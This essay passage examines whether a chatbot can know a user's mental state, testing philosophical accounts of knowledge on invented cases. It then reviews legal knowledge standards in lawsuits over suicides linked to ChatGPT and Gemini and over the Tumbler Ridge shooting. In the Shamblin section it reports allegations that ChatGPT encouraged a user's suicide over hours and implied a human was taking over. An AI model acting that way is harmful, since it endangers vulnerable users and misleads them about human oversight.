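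Text that the model wrote before the reply is better evidence. Many current models write out reasoning first, and if that reasoning contains "the user may be suicidal", those words were in the context when the model produced its answer. The relative's question can't have influenced them. But the model may not have used them. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content of such reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct.

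An investigator with access to the same version of the model can restore the conversation up to the disputed reply, including the system prompt and any saved notes. She can then test whether the reply was grounded by generating many replies with and without the messages that revealed the danger. If including those messages makes the replies better suited to a person in danger, the model was responding to them, regardless of its later reports about itself.

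## What it takes to know something about a user

Some researchers would not accept that a chatbot can have beliefs about its user, or even internal states that play the same role. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to treating language models as agents when they are only models. A model of a city's traffic can predict a jam, but nobody thinks it knows about the jam. If we assume for the sake of argument that a chatbot can have such beliefs or states, we can ask what else knowledge requires and whether a chatbot could meet those requirements.

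A false belief is never knowledge, which settles case C. Cases D and E are harder because what the chatbot conveys is true.

A few philosophers think true belief is enough for knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes Crispin Sartwell's view that a lucky guess isn't knowledge because it isn't a belief. A real belief, he argues, belongs to a system of related beliefs. But in case E, the brother's old conversations could give the chatbot a large and consistent set of beliefs about the user's depression, and it would still be odd to say that it knew. Most philosophers therefore add a further condition, but they disagree about what it should be.

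### Justified true belief

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out the definition that many philosophers then accepted. A person S knows that P if and only if:

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

Feldman and Conee (1985) hold in *Evidentialism* that justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. In case A, the user's plain statement is good evidence that she is desperate. In case B, the user has lost sleep and given away her dog. This is weaker evidence, but a doctor who read the same message would have reason to worry.

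Gettier showed that the definition is too broad. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket and it is true because of the coins in his own.

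Case E has the same structure. The saved note is evidence about the brother, but the chatbot's belief is true because the user is depressed. If only one person normally uses an account, the chatbot has as much reason to rely on the note as Smith had to rely on the president.

One early repair required that the believer's reasoning contain no false step. This rules out both cases as knowledge, since Smith falsely assumes that Jones will get the job and the chatbot falsely assumes that the user wrote the earlier messages. In other examples, described below, a belief seems to fall short of knowledge even though the reasoning contains no obvious false step.

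*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether language models respond to the quality of their evidence. GPT-3.5 was given science questions together with explanations that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. Its accuracy rose from 67 to 85 percent, so it was using the answers, but its stated confidence hardly changed, from 85 percent without an explanation to 84 percent with one. An explanation of an unrelated question lowered its confidence to 71 percent, though it should have made no difference. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones may do better, but the result suggests how a chatbot could rely on a saved note without considering where it came from.

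### Reliable processes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. On his account, such a belief is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through the laws of nature.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, set a less demanding standard for justification. On his account, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as memory or careful observation, and unjustified if it comes from something like wishful thinking or guesswork. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge holds that a person knows something if and only if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process produced her belief.

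This theory is easy to apply to machines because Goldman doesn't require believers to be able to state their reasons. A chatbot could know that its user is desperate even if it were bad at explaining how it could tell.

Reliability depends on the share of the resulting beliefs that are true, and therefore on who the users are. The invented detector described earlier catches 95 percent of users at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, but only one in eight of its flags is right in a general chatbot. A system that believed every flag there would be very unreliable. On a crisis line where half the users are at risk, the share of correct flags would be

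(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

The same software, processing the same message, could then provide knowledge on the crisis line but not in a general chatbot. Similarly, a doctor can reasonably diagnose malaria from a fever where malaria is common, but not where it is rare.

Goldman treats memory separately because even a perfect memory can't turn a false belief into a true one. A good memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that it generally produces true beliefs if the beliefs it started from were true. The resulting beliefs are justified only if the earlier ones were. In case E, the language model may use the note exactly as it should, but Goldman thinks knowledge requires the whole history of a belief to be sound, not only its last stage. If the product often credits one person's words to another, as it might on a shared family account, the history is unsound. If such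 mix-ups are very rare, the belief in case E is true and comes from a reliable process, so the case is a counterexample to simple reliabilism as well.

Goldman also recognised that how reliable a process is depends on how broadly one describes it. "Using saved notes" might produce true beliefs 90 percent of the time, and "using saved notes on an account that two people share" only half the time. If the description covers only a single event, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Goldman thought people ordinarily use broad descriptions, but he couldn't specify how broad. With a chatbot, one also has to decide whether the memory software is part of the process or only supplies its input.

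### Why stock sympathy is no evidence

Simple reliabilism gives an awkward result in case D. If 90 percent of users are carrying a lot, a chatbot that says so to everyone is right 90 percent of the time. The same problem arises with lotteries. Someone who believes her ticket has lost just because the odds are a million to one is almost certainly right, but most philosophers deny that she knows it before she hears the result.

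Probability theory shows what is missing in case D. As Kim and colleagues explain, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if and only if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), and it is irrelevant if the two are equal. Let H be "this user is carrying a lot" and E be "the chatbot tells her so". By Bayes' rule,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often the chatbot makes the remark to people who are carrying a lot with how often it makes the remark to everyone else. If the two rates are the same, the ratio is 1 and the remark leaves the probability unchanged. Here are three invented chatbots, assuming that 30 percent of users are carrying a lot:

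| Remark made to users who are carrying a lot | Remark made to other users | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a user who receives the remark is carrying a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |

The chatbot in case D is like the ones in the first two rows. Anyone who saw its reply would learn almost nothing about the student, even though the remark is true and may have comforted her. The chatbot in the last row misses many more people who are carrying a lot, but anyone who sees its remark learns something about the user.

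To measure the ratio, a researcher has to compare replies to many users whose state she has established independently. She can't measure it from a single conversation, which is partly why stock sympathy is so convincing. The student sees only the remark that fits her, not the thousands of identical remarks made to other people.

The same formula applies to what users write. The message in case B is evidence of desperation if desperate people send such messages more often than other people do. The novelist's message in case C is identical and has the same likelihood ratio, so a chatbot can have equally good evidence there and still be wrong.

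### Telling one user from another

Goldman (1976) proposed in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* that a person knows something is true only if he can distinguish the actual situation from relevant alternatives in which it is false. In his best-known example, Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. Most people would say he knows it is. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look real from the road, and Henry happens to be looking at a genuine barn. Most people would then no longer say he knows, although his evidence is the same and the barn still caused his belief.

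Goldman's example of twins is closer to cases B and C. Sam sees Judy and correctly identifies her, but he would also have mistaken her twin sister Trudy for her. If Trudy is a relevant alternative, Sam doesn't know that he is looking at Judy. The messages in B and C are even more alike than twins are, so a system that has only the message can't tell the women in those two cases apart.

Whether the belief in case B is knowledge therefore depends on whether fiction is a relevant alternative. It clearly is on a service for novelists, and it may be in a general chatbot too, because many people use chatbots to write stories. The system can get better evidence by asking the user whether she is safe.

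A system can know something about a user even if it would get some other cases wrong. In another of Goldman's examples, Oscar correctly identifies a dachshund as a dog, although he would also mistake a wolf for one. He still knows the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look different. Similarly, a chatbot that mistakes a page of gloomy song lyrics for a confession may still know that the woman in case A is desperate.

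Goldman left open how to decide which alternatives are relevant. One view is that the believer's circumstances determine this. He was more attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" doesn't fully determine it, and that it also depends on which possibilities a speaker has in mind. Suppose the woman in case B has a sister who never considers that the message might have been fiction, while an engineer at the company sees fiction in the logs every day. The sister and the engineer could agree on what happened but disagree about whether the chatbot knew.

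### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick offered a simpler test in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He replaced justification with two conditions:

- If p were false, S would not believe it.
- If p were true, S would believe it.

The condition about falsehood is called the sensitivity condition. Nozick added that S must use the same method in the imagined situation as in the real one.

Cases D and E clearly fail the sensitivity condition. If the student had had an easy week, the chatbot would still have told her that she was carrying a lot. If the woman in case E were well, the note about her brother would still be in her saved memory. Case A passes, because a sincere user who was fine would not have written that she was desperate.

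Case B probably passes too. If the woman were not desperate, she would most likely have slept and kept her dog, and would have written something else. It doesn't matter that novelists elsewhere send the same words, unless she writes fiction herself. But case B has trouble meeting the other condition, because she could easily have been just as desperate and asked only for help with the letter, and the chatbot would not have detected her desperation.

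If knowledge requires sensitivity, the chatbot in case A could know that the user is desperate without knowing that she isn't a cheerful actress pretending perfectly. If she were such an actress, the chatbot would still believe that she wasn't. This is strange because anyone who is desperate is not a cheerful actress, so it seems that a system that knows she is desperate could simply infer that she isn't one. Nozick accepted this consequence, but many philosophers think it refutes his account.

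The safety condition, which Ernest Sosa defended in 1999, avoids the problem. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in situations much like the real one where S forms it in the same way. A perfect impostor would be a remote possibility in most conversations, so it doesn't make the belief in case A unsafe. The belief in case B is safe only if such messages are rarely fiction.

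Safety handles case E less well. Suppose the woman has been depressed for years. She could not easily have been well, so the chatbot's belief could not easily have been false, even though the note is about someone else. Defenders of safety can reply that similar beliefs produced by the same method also matter, and a product that mixes up people's notes could easily produce a false belief about the next user. The same reply works for a student in case D whose burdens are permanent.

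A belief can also be safe because it makes itself true. Goldman imagines a person whose beliefs about himself come true a moment later because he holds them, and argues that this doesn't justify those beliefs. Similarly, a chatbot could make a tired user feel overwhelmed by telling her that she is. Its remark might then be true every time, even though it didn't depend on how she felt before.

### Learning from what the user says

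In case A, the user tells the chatbot what state she is in, so it doesn't have to infer this from signs. People learn much of what they know about each other's feelings this way. On a common view of testimony, a speaker passes on knowledge she already has. If the woman knows she is desperate and sincerely says so, a listener who believes it because she said so comes to know it too.

Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs in order to know something he is told. Followers of David Hume think he needs independent reasons to trust the speaker, while followers of Thomas Reid think he may trust her unless something suggests he shouldn't. Case A is knowledge on either view, as long as people who write such things to a chatbot usually mean them and nothing in the conversation suggests a joke or a test.

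In case B, the chatbot can know from the woman's testimony that she hasn't slept and has given her dog away. It has to infer that she is desperate. She may not have admitted this to herself, but others may still be able to learn it from her words. Jennifer Lackey, who doubts that testimony always passes on the speaker's own knowledge, describes a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately, so her pupils learn something she doesn't believe.

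The novelist in case C isn't testifying, because she doesn't present her words as true of herself. In case E, the brother did testify, but about himself.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, doubts that language models take part in testimony in the ordinary sense, because they don't trust speakers under shared norms as normal hearers do, and they don't take responsibility for what they say. If this is right, the label "testimony" is wrong for case A, but the user's statement is still strong evidence, and the other accounts still count the chatbot's belief as knowledge.

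### Knowledge as basic, and knowledge as an achievement

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), treats knowledge as a basic state of mind and uses it to explain the others. To believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it, and a person's evidence consists of what she knows. He thinks that knowledge requires something like safety, but argues that it is a mistake to look for an ingredient that turns true belief into knowledge.

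On this view there is no checklist for case B, but the view does limit what the chatbot can use as evidence. In both B and C, its evidence can include the fact that the message contains certain words. In B it can also include the fact that the woman hasn't slept, if the chatbot knows this from what she wrote. In C it can't, because the novelist has slept well. The chatbot can therefore have less evidence in C than in B, even though the text is identical and it can't detect the difference.

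Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, such as careful inquiry that aims at the truth and succeeds for that reason. Fierro and colleagues retell her example of a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because the evidence was fabricated. Somebody secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge acted well, but that isn't why the right person was sentenced. Case E is similar if the memory software normally works well.

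### The verdicts

| Account | A: she says she is desperate | B: she only hints at it | C: the novelist | D: stock sympathy | E: the brother's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | Yes, her statement is good evidence | Yes, if the hints are strong enough | No, false | No, the remark doesn't rest on evidence about her | Yes, if the note is good evidence, which is Gettier's objection |
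| Reliable process | Yes, if such statements are usually true | Yes, if most people who write this are desperate | No, false | Yes, if nearly all users are carrying a lot, which is a weakness of the account | Yes, if mix-ups are rare |
| Telling relevant alternatives apart | Yes, if a pretence is not a relevant alternative | Only if fiction is not a relevant alternative | No, false | No, it would say the same if she were fine | No, the note would be the same if she were well |
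| Nozick's conditions | Yes, she would not have written this if she were fine | Doubtful, since she could easily have hidden it | No, false | No, not sensitive | No, not sensitive |
| Safety | Yes, if she could not easily have been pretending | Yes, if such messages are seldom fiction | No, false | No, it could easily be false of her or the next user | No, if one counts similar mix-ups |
| Testimony | Yes, if she is sincere | Only about the sleep and the dog | No, she isn't testifying | No, she told it nothing of the kind | No, the brother spoke about himself |
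| Knowledge as basic | Yes | A matter of judgement | No, false | No | No |
| Virtue | Yes, if the belief is true because of how the system formed it | Yes, on the same condition | No, false | No, the remark doesn't aim at the truth about her | No, it is true by luck |

The accounts agree about cases A and C. If an account counts D or E as knowledge, most philosophers treat that as a reason to revise the account. Only case B remains open, and the answer depends mostly on two facts, namely how many people send such messages without being desperate and whether the system can find out if a particular user is desperate.

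### Having information and using it

Having information available is different from knowing it. A doctor whose patient's chart lies unread on her desk has the information available, but she doesn't know what is in it. Similarly, when people point out after a crisis that the chatbot "had all the information", as they often do, that doesn't show that it knew the user's situation.

Goldman also imagines that the twins, Judy and Trudy, have differently shaped eyebrows. Sam's eyes register the difference, but he has never learned to connect it with either sister, so he still can't tell them apart. Goldman describes a perceiver as a mechanism with two parts, one that turns sensory stimulation into an internal state and one that turns this state into beliefs. A difference registered by the first part doesn't help Sam if the second part doesn't use it.

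Information about a user can get stuck at several points in a chatbot:

- It can be in a saved note that the software doesn't retrieve.
- It can be in the context without affecting the activations that shape the reply.
- It can be in those activations and still not change what the chatbot writes.

In the experiments described earlier, some information was present in the model's activations but didn't affect its replies. For example, a probe identified emotions more often than the model named them. Attention doesn't solve this problem, because one part of a text can influence how the model processes another part without changing the reply.

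To count as knowledge, the information would have to reach whatever functions as belief in the model, but it would not have to appear in the reply. A doctor who has read a chart and decides not to mention it still knows what is in it. So a chatbot that writes the letter in case B without any sign of concern may or may not have a belief about the woman's state. The likelihood ratio in case D has the same limit. A ratio of 1 shows that the remark carries no information about the student, but the network may still have registered that she is tired.

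The test of belief described earlier, which asks several questions in copies of the same conversation, could help settle this. It would show that the model can use the information, though it may not have done so in the original reply.

### Definitions for language models, and what experts think of them

Fierro and colleagues turned five accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. They count a model as believing a proposition if it gives that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives.

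| Definition | M knows p if and only if |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and M believes p and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies p is false |
| Justified true belief | p is true, M believes p, and one can partly interpret how M arrived at it |
| Knowledge as basic | M's "knowledge bank" includes p |
| Virtue | p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief |
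| Prediction | M probably knows p, and probably knows the relevant things that follow from it, in the true-belief sense |

Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Nozick, although his account uses sensitivity instead of justification. Their version of Williamson's view is also doubtful, because he holds that one can know only what is true, and a knowledge bank such as saved memory can contain false notes.

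They illustrated the definitions by asking Llama 3 8B, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals. It said yes and gave sound reasons, so it knew this by the justified definition. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So it didn't know by the strict true-belief definition, though it did by the prediction definition, because its rule that mammals don't lay eggs is right most of the time. The strict definition seems too demanding for people as well, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

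The virtue definition is the most interesting one for statements about users. If a chatbot says "you are carrying a lot" because training rewarded warmth, the remark does not count as knowledge under this definition, even if it is true. Fierro and colleagues admit that testing for intellectual virtue in a model is an open problem. When the information is in the context, they propose checking whether the model used it to produce the statement, which is close to the test for grounded output.

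They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36 percent computer scientists. Agreement here means a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and disagreement means a score of 1 or 2.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
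| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Few respondents (22 percent of the philosophers and 7 percent of the computer scientists) disagreed that non-human entities can know things. The philosophers' doubts were therefore mostly specific to language models.

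The groups were small, and the 11 percent of philosophers who said that models already know things amount to about six people. The survey dates from 2024 and asked about knowledge in general. Someone could think that a model knows the capital of France but deny that it knows anything about its user.

### How errors come to light

The accounts so far examine one belief at a time, but Reynolds examines the whole system and asks how a new fact could correct it. This system, which Reynolds calls an "arrangement", is a language model together with the prompts, records, tools and people that can affect its output on a given task. Its "truth-tracking profile" describes the routes by which facts can influence the output, such as records, measurements or user reports, and which of these routes can check the others. The profile is meant to explain when a system gets things right, not to define knowledge.

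Training text reflects past corrections, so a model can be right about many stable facts without checking them. A fact that arises after training can affect the model's output only through information the model receives during use. How a user feels tonight is always such a fact, and in a typed chat that information comes mainly from what she writes.

According to Reynolds, a system can correct fresh errors about something only if it has five features to some degree:

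- Access: changes in the thing itself reach the system.
- Detection: the system can register a mismatch.
- Independence: the check doesn't just repeat the original error.
- Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
- Uptake: the system can change its output for the better in time.

Suppose a chatbot takes the novelist in case C to be desperate and asks whether she is safe. She replies that she is writing a scene, and the chatbot changes its approach. This exchange has all five features. A second classifier that scored only her original message would not have been independent. The correction lasts only for the conversation unless the product saves it and uses it later.

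Reynolds also describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. The only defect is that everyone ignores the alerts. A product has the same defect if its monitoring classifier correctly flags a user in danger but the flags change nothing.

Some philosophers suggest that a model has contact with the world through its users, because real things shape what users write. Reynolds replies that this contact is second-hand and that nothing in the exchange reveals when the user is wrong. This reply is convincing when a user describes a letter from her landlord, but weaker when she describes herself, because she is still there to correct the chatbot. But she can also be wrong about herself, and a typed chat may offer no independent way to find out.

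Reynolds proposes testing the theory by giving a medical system either a search tool or a measuring tool. If the theory is right, the search tool should mainly help with questions that existing guidelines answer, and the measuring tool with questions about a particular patient's present condition. Applied to chatbots, the theory suggests that better saved memory should help much more with what a user said last month than with how she feels now. Reynolds has not yet run such tests on real systems, and acknowledges that the same pattern could also follow from a simpler theory, that a system does better whenever it has more relevant information.

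### Is it only a dispute about a word?

A sceptic might say that once we have established what information a chatbot had and how it used that information, there is nothing left to discover. Whether to call this knowledge would then be a decision about how to use the word "knowledge".

But the conditions in these accounts also predict different errors:

| If a belief about the user lacks this | the system will go wrong when |
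|---|---|
| Sensitivity | she recovers and it goes on treating her as depressed |
| Safety | circumstances change slightly, for example when more users write fiction |
| A reliable process | it deals with its ordinary users, many of whom it will misjudge |
| A sincere source | she is joking, lying or testing it |
| Consistency with its other beliefs | someone asks the same thing in different words |
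| Any influence on the reply | she gives clear signs and it carries on as before |

Two systems can be equally accurate today and still differ in these ways. Suppose that 80 of a college's 100 students are overwhelmed during exams, and only 20 of the 100 are overwhelmed afterwards. One chatbot treats every student as overwhelmed. Another judges from what each student writes, and correctly identifies 80 percent of those who are overwhelmed and 80 percent of those who aren't.

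| | Right during exams | Right after exams |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone as overwhelmed | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Judges from what students write | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Comparing the two chatbots only during exams would show no difference in accuracy, but someone who asked whether their beliefs were sensitive would expect the first chatbot to fail as soon as exams ended.

The sceptic is right about some of the remaining disagreements. If two people agree about every situation in which a chatbot would go wrong, but disagree about whether fiction was a relevant alternative in case B, they may well be disagreeing only about what "know" means.

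## Claims in court that a chatbot or its maker knew about a user's state

A court can decide a lawsuit over a chatbot without settling what knowledge is. Judges and juries apply several legal standards, and a company can meet some of them even if nobody there was aware of the user. The relevant standard depends largely on whether the plaintiffs say the model, the monitoring software or the staff knew. The accounts of the cases below consist mostly of unproven allegations.

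### Legal standards of knowledge

A person has actual knowledge of a fact if she is aware of it. This is the legal standard closest to the everyday meaning of "know". Plaintiffs usually have to prove it indirectly, from emails, records of what she opened, or what she did next.

Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to a party because the party should have had it. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk and could not show how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that if the store had not inspected the aisle within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the milk had been there long enough for a careful employee to find it. The store could then be liable even though no employee had seen the milk.

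In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Lawyers call this willful blindness.

Foreseeability concerns risks rather than facts about a particular person. A driver who speeds past a school can foresee that a child may run into the road, though he knows of no particular child. A family can likewise argue that OpenAI should have foreseen suicides among vulnerable users even if it had no information about their son.

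How much a company must do about a foreseeable risk depends partly on the cost. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Juries don't calculate these numbers, but the formula explains why the same evidence can require one response and not another. A risk of suicide too small to justify sending police to a user's home can still be enough to require a helpline.

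### The model: Raine and Shamblin

Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin both told ChatGPT outright that they were thinking of suicide, according to their families. Those statements were in the model's context, so it did not have to infer the danger from hints, as it would in case B.

Adam's parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

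This defence concerns what caused the death, but it also tends to support the claim that the model had detected the danger. ChatGPT presumably doesn't recommend crisis services to teenagers who ask only about homework, so more than 100 referrals are good evidence that its replies depended on what Adam wrote. They don't show that every reply did, including those the family complains about, because a model can respond to a danger in one message and not in the next.

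OpenAI also blames the death on Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, in a passage of its answer reprinted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. If this means that OpenAI could not foresee users writing about suicide, it is hard to reconcile with the referrals, because the company had trained ChatGPT to respond to such users. The claim is more plausible if it means that OpenAI could not foresee the particular way Adam used the product.

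Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide during an hours-long exchange. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law describe them as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter. The suit is civil, and the accusation supports a claim of negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff use the breach of a safety law to show carelessness. The family also sues for aiding and encouraging suicide, defective design and failure to warn.

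These claims require different states of mind. Under California's penal code, the crime of aiding a suicide requires deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging it. Involuntary manslaughter can be based on criminal negligence, which California courts judge by what a reasonable person would have realised, so the manslaughter claim doesn't require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew of Zane. The encouragement claim is harder to prove because the encouraging words came from a model, which is not a legal person, so the family has to show a deliberate act by the people who designed or released the model.

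When the parents sued in November 2025, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. The alleged announcement that a human was taking over, described earlier, could matter because it would have given Zane reason to think somebody at the company was aware of him.

Some of the same lawyers have also argued almost the reverse, that ChatGPT is bad at noticing distress. In the petition to handle the cases together, attached to Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they allege that the chatbot "frequently fails to detect or appropriately respond to signs of acute distress". Plaintiffs are allowed to plead alternatives like these. If the model detected the danger and carried on, the family can argue that the product made things worse for someone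 it had identified as vulnerable. If the model detected nothing, they can argue that a product sold as attentive and empathetic was defective, and so can win without proving that the model knew anything.

### The monitoring software: Raine and Carrier

In their August 2025 complaint, the Raines separately allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. It allegedly scored 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent.

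If the scores were well calibrated, so that 90 percent of messages with a score of 90 percent really were about self-harm, the number of correct flags among those 181 messages would be at least

23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5 ≈ 100

So the software very probably identified the subject many times, but the novelist in case C would also score highly. Repetition over months is better evidence of danger than any single score, although a novelist can also write about one character for months.

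The timing of the scores also matters. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's conversations in real time, which is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report that OpenAI was not yet searching for signs of self-harm in the spring of 2025. Scores produced while Adam was alive are evidence of what the product detected, but scores calculated afterwards by running the software on his messages show only what it could have detected, which is evidence for constructive knowledge. OpenAI's logs should show when the software produced them.

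The Raines' argument works on either basis. They allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. If so, the company already had the precaution, and B in Hand's formula, the burden of taking it, would be small. OpenAI again answers that ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to help, so by its account the product did respond.

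Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports on the Carrier case, in which a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's death. The mother alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times without any human reviewing the conversations. If this is true, no employee had actual knowledge of the daughter's state, and the mother has to argue that a careful company would have found out. OpenAI's defence in Raine, that the chatbot pointed the user to help, would answer her claim only if ChatGPT did the same for her daughter.

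Whether a careful company would have found out depends on how many conversations it would have to read. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 1.35 million users a week who, by the earlier estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal planning, the work would take

1,350,000 × 10 / 60 = 225,000 hours a week

or about 5,600 people working full time. A court might well decide that OpenAI did not have to review every such user. It would be cheaper to have software pick out those who return to the subject again and again, and a user who did so 41 times would be near the front of that queue.

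A suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot raises the same issue. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the allegations of a father whose son, Jonathan Gavalas, died by suicide. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that the company never restricted it.

Counts like these give companies a reason not to monitor users, because a good detector produces a record that plaintiffs can later use against the company that installed it. Lior warns that a broad legal duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring for this reason. She expects courts to reject willful blindness where there is clear evidence of serious harm, which would remove much of the advantage of not monitoring.

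### Why a flag is not automatically the company's knowledge

A company has no mind, so the law attributes to it what certain people know, which lawyers call imputation. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a company has notice of a fact if one of its agents knows it, or has reason to know it, and the fact matters to that agent's duties. A safety reviewer who reads that a user is planning violence gives her employer notice even if she tells no one, but a cook in the company canteen who hears the same thing from a friend probably doesn't, because it doesn't matter to the cook's duties. There are exceptions to the rule, such as for an employee who is secretly working against the company.

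This rule doesn't cover software, because an agent is a person who agrees to act for another and under that person's control, and a program can't agree to anything. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a classifier gives a message a score of 95 percent and no employee opens it, the rule about agents doesn't attribute knowledge of the score to OpenAI.

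A company may be liable even if nobody read its detector's results. A plaintiff can argue that staff should have known about the user's state, because they could have opened the record or because the company built the detector to find such users. A plaintiff can also argue that the company chose not to know, by deliberately arranging for nobody to read the results.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the question was whether the party that profited knew of the other side's mistake. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The programs followed fixed rules, so the programmer's expectations were a sensible guide to what they would do. Such expectations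 are a much poorer guide to what a language model would say to Zane Shamblin, because nobody wrote a rule for its replies to him.

A company has a weaker defence if it blames the chatbot as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay. So a company can be responsible for what its chatbot says even if the law does not treat the company as knowing all the information its chatbot has received.

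### People: Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account in 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it that June without telling the police. She later opened another account.

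In this case, OpenAI accepts that people at the company had information about the user. Lior reports the company's explanation that the content did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, which requires evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The plaintiffs in 41 suits include survivors, relatives of the victims, the province and the school district. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), they allege that two of the employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

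If that is true, the employees' knowledge is easily imputed to OpenAI, because assessing such accounts was their job. The dispute is over what they knew. They could know what she had written and believe, perhaps correctly, that she was dangerous, but they could hardly know of an attack that was eight months away and that she may not yet have planned. A threat can be credible even if the person never carries it out, so the plaintiffs need to show that what the employees had read required OpenAI to act, not that the employees foresaw the shooting.

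In a brief of November 18, OpenAI pointed out that the user's average use had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. It also argued that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These facts weaken the claim that OpenAI could have identified the target, or noticed preparations in the final months. They matter less to the decision in June 2025, when she was writing far more often and staff had her account open.

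Nobody outside the case can check OpenAI's description yet. OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district reply that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages containing more than 29,000 messages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. The count of 29,000 may include ChatGPT's replies.

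Gold (2026), in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*, reports that Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities. The apology doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report her, because people can apologise for lawful decisions.

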